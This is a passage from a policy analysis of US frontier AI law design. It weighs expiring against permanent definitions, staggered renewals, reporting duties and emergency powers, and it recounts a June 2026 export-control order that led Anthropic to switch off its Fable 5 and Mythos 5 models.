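The example leaves out the burden of over-broad rules. If the chance of a new paradigm is 30 percent, the permanent neutral law provides about half a year more coverage than the expiring narrow one. That gain would justify requiring a short incident report from a few dozen extra companies, but probably not nine years of yearly audits for thousands of them.

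It also leaves out amendments between votes. Legislators can change an expiring law early if they are worried enough, which would shorten the gaps in its coverage. But they might also put off an urgent amendment because a renewal was only a year away.

The example's largest omission is that it treats a year of lapse and a year of coverage gap as equally bad. A lapse leaves every frontier model uncovered, while a gap leaves only the new kind uncovered. If a year of lapse is twice as harmful, the expiring law beats the permanent narrow one only if p is above 46 percent. But if the new systems were far more dangerous than the old ones, missing them for a year could be worse than losing every report on ordinary chatbots.

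A new paradigm could also make a lapse more likely, because legislators would have more to argue about. A renewal that only changed a date might pass easily, but one that had to define an unfamiliar technology could draw lobbying from the companies building it. The 20 percent estimate for a lapse would then be too low for the renewal meant to close the gap.

### Keeping the deadline without the lapse

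Legislators could write the law so that it stays in force until its replacement takes effect. In the example, that would remove the 0.4 years of lapses and leave an expected gap of 2.25p years. The expiring law would then have a smaller expected gap than a permanent narrow one, however unlikely a new paradigm was.

However, the calculation assumes that legislators would still hold the votes and update the definition four times out of five. With no risk of a lapse, they could skip the votes, and the expiry date would become little more than a review clause. If the chance of an update at each scheduled vote fell below 55 percent, this design would be worse than an ordinary permanent law. The design still seems worth having, because the old duties would stay in force if a vote were missed.

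The wording would have to end the old law on the date the new duties start. If the old law ended when the president signed the new one, there would still be a gap, because no duties would apply during an 18-month preparation period.

Automatic short extensions keep more of the pressure on legislators to vote. A law could continue for six months if they hadn't voted by the deadline, and for six more if they still hadn't. That would have prevented both short lapses of the information-sharing act but only postponed the end of the chemical plant program.

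Legislators who know that an extension is coming will probably treat the final date as the real one. Drafters could therefore make the extension unpleasant for developers, for example by lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations until Congress voted. Developers would then have a reason to ask Congress to act. But if they expected the law to expire when the extensions ran out, they might accept a year of extra reports to be free of it afterward.

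Staggered expiry dates would keep a single failed vote from ending all the rules at once. The Great American AI Act put all of its rules on one date. Suppose the rules on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports each came up for renewal every three years, one in each year, with the same invented 20 percent chance of a lapse. If the votes were independent, the chance of losing all three in one cycle would be 0.8 percent (0.2³), compared with 20 percent if one vote covered all three. But the chance of losing at least one would rise from 20 percent to 49 percent (1 − 0.8³).

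In practice the votes wouldn't be independent, because the same committee chairman or the same few companies could block all three. Staggering is attractive mainly because it would put an AI bill in front of legislators every year. If they were willing to update the shared definition in any of those bills, the average wait between the arrival of a new kind of AI and the next vote would be six months instead of 18. Drafters would need to be careful about parts that depend on each other, since audits are no use if the office that licenses the auditors has expired.

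### A reporting duty beneath the narrow rules

A broad, permanent reporting duty could help officials notice a new kind of AI, which none of those repairs does. It could accompany a narrow law whose heavier requirements expire.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create a public registry of large frontier developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The registry would list a company only if it had trained, or begun to train, a model that meets the Act's definition. Like the rest of the law, it would leave out a company whose new method falls outside that definition. A registry based on spending, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, would include that company as long as it was large.

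The report could be short. A company might have to tell the government when it has built a system that performs about as well as the models the law covers but falls outside the law's definition, and explain how the system learns. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a related plan that would require companies to disclose AI's role in developing new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such disclosures would be useful here because AI systems that do research may well find the next method of building AI.

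Suppose such a duty let legislators fix a permanent narrow law in three years instead of four. Suppose it also raised the chance that they would update an expiring law at each renewal from 80 to 90 percent, because they knew what had changed. The expiring law would then beat the permanent one only if the chance of a new paradigm exceeded about 34 percent, up from 23. With these numbers, better information helps both designs but helps the permanent one more.

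Officials also have to pass on what they learn. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to its definition of a covered model at least every two years (ETO AGORA, 2024). The bill also covered specialized models designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry or hacking, which a test for general-purpose models could miss. But a model still had to exceed 10^26 operations to be covered, and Congress could ignore the recommendations.

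A reporting duty would mostly shorten the time before officials noticed a dangerous system, though it can't stop anybody from releasing one. This time may be the easiest part of the delay to reduce, since doing so doesn't require legislators to agree on anything new.

### How the executive filled a gap in June 2026

When no law fits a new danger, officials can look for one that nearly fits. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter required the company to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, including foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

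No federal statute gave officials a clear power to stop the release of a dangerous model of any kind. This gap was wider than the one that opens when a new paradigm makes an existing law's definition of a frontier model outdated, but in either case officials would have much the same choice between waiting for Congress and stretching an older power.

Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. One, from a 2018 statute, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, including close allies.

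The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software wasn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't already have that power. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control law that worried both developers and their customers.

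Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

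Other federal powers were no better suited. The law behind most economic sanctions bars the president from controlling "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. An order on foreign threats to American information technology targeted imports.

A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later Lutnick exempted some trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos, but not those on Fable. The department withdrew the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), ending the episode after 18 days.

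Officials closed this gap far faster than any legislature could have. Supporters of narrow laws can therefore fairly argue that officials can still act when a law's definitions miss a dangerous system. That makes a coverage gap less worrying than it seems, at least if the system belongs to a well-known American company that runs it on its own computers and obeys the government.

But export law suited the purpose only by luck. It restricted foreigners, and Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell quickly enough which users were foreign. A company that had already checked its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans. The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so they would help much less once a developer had published a model's weights.

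The order created no continuing duty to report incidents or test models, and Anthropic had no hearing before it took effect. Bullock expects that without legislation, officials will keep handling such risks case by case, using powers of doubtful legality. That is a poor substitute for a law that covers the right systems, but it is better than having no way to stop a dangerous system.

### Emergency powers written in advance

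Congress could give officials a proper power before they need it. Almost as soon as the draft SAFE AI Act became law, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to halt a model. Most of the bill's other measures would take effect after 18 months. This sequence makes sense because an agency needs time to set testing standards, while a secretary can sign an order on the first day.

Such a power would work against a new kind of AI only if the law's definitions covered it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend or restrict only a "frontier model". If a system learned in a new way and fell outside the definition of that term, the Secretary couldn't use the emergency power against it. Officials would again have to stretch export law to deal with the systems they understood least.

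Defining an emergency power by the danger a model poses, without reference to how it was trained, would close this gap. Broad wording does the least harm in this part of a frontier AI law, because an emergency order names one model and one developer and so doesn't put duties on thousands of bystanders. The procedure can supply the precision, and the July bill already provides much of it through written findings, hearings and early end dates.

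A badly written emergency power could leave the government weaker than it is now. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported four days after the leak that Anthropic would change the draft.

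Emergency powers also work only if someone notices the danger in time and is willing to act. Lutnick signed the June order within weeks of Fable's release despite his earlier skepticism, but only after another company had raised the alarm. Without a reporting duty, an official with a broad emergency power would have to hope for another such warning.
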